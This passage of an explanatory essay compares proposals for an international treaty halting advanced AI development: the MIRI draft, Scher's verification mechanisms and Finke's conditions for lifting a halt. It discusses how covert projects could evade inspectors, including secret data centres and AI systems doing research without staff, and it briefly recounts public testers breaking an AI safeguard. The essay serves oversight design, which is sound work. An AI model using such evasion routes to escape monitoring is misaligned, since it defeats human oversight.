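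If an international finding relied on evaluations like these, the developer could suppress evidence against itself. Under the White House accord, the company also hires its own outside auditor or evaluator, who may hope to be hired again.

The MIRI draft takes control away from the developer by having the technical body's own officials run the tests. It also voids non-disclosure terms that would stop a whistleblower from reporting a violation or an activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. This protection covers contractors, so it might have applied to an evaluator in METR's position, though probably not if the evaluator were disclosing an ordinary test result.

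The members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body, adopt its budget and decide how much each of them pays. The companies the body is most likely to stop are American and Chinese, and either government could respond to an unwelcome pause by refusing to agree to the next budget. The draft doesn't guarantee the body a minimum income or keep the old budget in force during a dispute.

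Scher suggests placing full-time auditors from the verification authority inside the organisations most likely to break the rules. The precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They observe daily operations and do not depend on the plant's owner for access. Under an AI treaty, a rival government would believe the inspectors only if they were foreign, and the Commission never had to use foreign inspectors.

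Scher also proposes giving insiders a reason to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. It could also require five or more employees from different divisions to sign statements that their organisation is not doing forbidden research. Scher thinks such statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

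Host governments are harder to deal with because inspectors need their consent to enter the country. Scher describes a possible compromise in which an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, approves searches, and the host cannot veto a particular search. A similar arrangement could work for pauses if governments agreed in advance to a panel of judges who would decide whether a veto was justified.

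### What no trigger would catch

#### Models that already exist

A limit on training does not restrict the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so they think it infeasible to stop people from using them. The draft also limits further training but not prompting, and they acknowledge that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. The technical body could discover this, but it would have no power to pause the model.

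The drafters thought this gap tolerable in August 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI substantially. But they accepted that training limits would not be enough once a finished system was dangerous to run. A year later, OpenAI found that Astra, a finished model, was dangerous to use, though the danger was cyberattack rather than AI research. By the drafters' argument, a treaty adopted now would probably need controls on use. They warn that monitoring use would become harder, or even impossible, as models improve.

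#### Research too small to see

Forbidden research could also continue below any limit on training. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent. Monitoring under the MIRI draft would not cover clusters that small, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

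His paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking that research has stopped. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most useful for finding secret projects. At organisations that had declared themselves, automated tools could read code and experiment logs and report only signs of a violation. Inspectors could also check every training run on monitored chips for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A secret laboratory might invent such a method on a few hidden chips, but inspectors would catch it if it tried to use the method in a large monitored data centre.

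Capability tests could also suggest that somebody had done forbidden research, if models improved although their developers had stayed within the training limits. Scher thinks such a result could justify only further investigation, partly because nobody can reliably predict how much capability a given amount of training should produce. An agreement would then need rules on who investigates and what they must find, separate from its rules on when a model is too dangerous.

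Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. This problem would get worse if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a covert project would then need chips but no expert staff who might reveal it.

#### Soldiers and states outside the treaty

The MIRI draft covers military data centres, but at sensitive sites it gives foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on technical monitoring. It compares this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors at former missile factories could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left, but could not go inside. Those checks worked because missiles had to leave through the gate, whereas an AI model can be used without leaving the building, and measurements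 of power and network traffic would give inspectors only some clues about what it can do.

Inspectors would have no right of access in states that have not joined. Some states may stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and Scher and colleagues treat even one ASI built outside their agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If export controls failed, members would have to rely on Protective Actions, with most of the evidence coming from intelligence services.

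Taiwan is a more peaceful precedent. It is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The drafters suggest the same arrangement for AI, which matters because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. This arrangement would work for a government willing to accept inspections but unable to sign the treaty, though not for one that refuses both.

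### Who may declare the danger over

Drafters have written much more about imposing a halt than about lifting one. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". People can support that wording without agreeing on who would decide whether either condition had been met.

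In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Finke assumes a compute cap signed by China and the NATO countries and examines eight earlier regimes, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies the circumstances in which its purpose is fulfilled and the treaty lapses. Instead, they set time limits or let individual countries withdraw, usually after a notice period.

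Finke thinks governments would resist letting a council of experts decide when AI has become safe enough to develop. Governments might weigh mass unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the council, or they might all be more or less cautious than its members. The council could then keep a restriction that governments wanted to end, or end one they wanted to keep. Countries that foresaw this might not join the agreement.

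Asking the council to judge something narrower would reduce the disagreement, but a safeguard can pass a narrow test before it is reliable. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have relied on a safeguard that soon failed.

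Governments could instead wait to lift the restrictions until AI systems had stopped causing harm. Finke notes that somebody who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents deliberately, and that a period without incidents under a cap would not show that development without a cap was safe. Companies would have the opposite incentive, and might meet the treaty's condition without reducing the underlying danger.

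Finke recommends restricting development immediately and setting the conditions for relaxing the limits later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members were too uncertain to commit to specific measures and agreed to do research first, with no binding limits on emissions. Finke would put limits before research because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The proposal answers the question of who may relax the limits better than the others do, since the organisation would write the conditions for relaxing them and governments would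 have to approve those conditions. It is less clear who would later certify that the conditions had been met. Finke describes the organisation as "determining satisfaction" of them, which suggests that it would, but that would bring back the objection to an expert council.

Finke's plan also lets a deadlock end the halt, whereas the MIRI draft prolongs the halt when parties disagree. Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to resume development could refuse both. Finke suggests that agreement among only some signatories might be enough to move to the next stage. That would protect the halt if the United States and China both wanted it, but would do little if one of them did not.

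A fixed cap would also become less restrictive over five years. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI's drafters cite, a permitted run at the end of that period could match one that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. After the two-year extension, the factor would be 2,187. Finke accepts that a cap would not stop progress by itself, but the plan contains no separate procedure for lowering it. The cap might therefore stop restraining anyone while the parties are still negotiating when to relax it.

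Individual governments could leave earlier, after announcing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started to build one. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The United States used such a right in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the NPT. The MIRI draft's stricter terms would make it much harder for a government to leave after deciding by itself that the danger was over.
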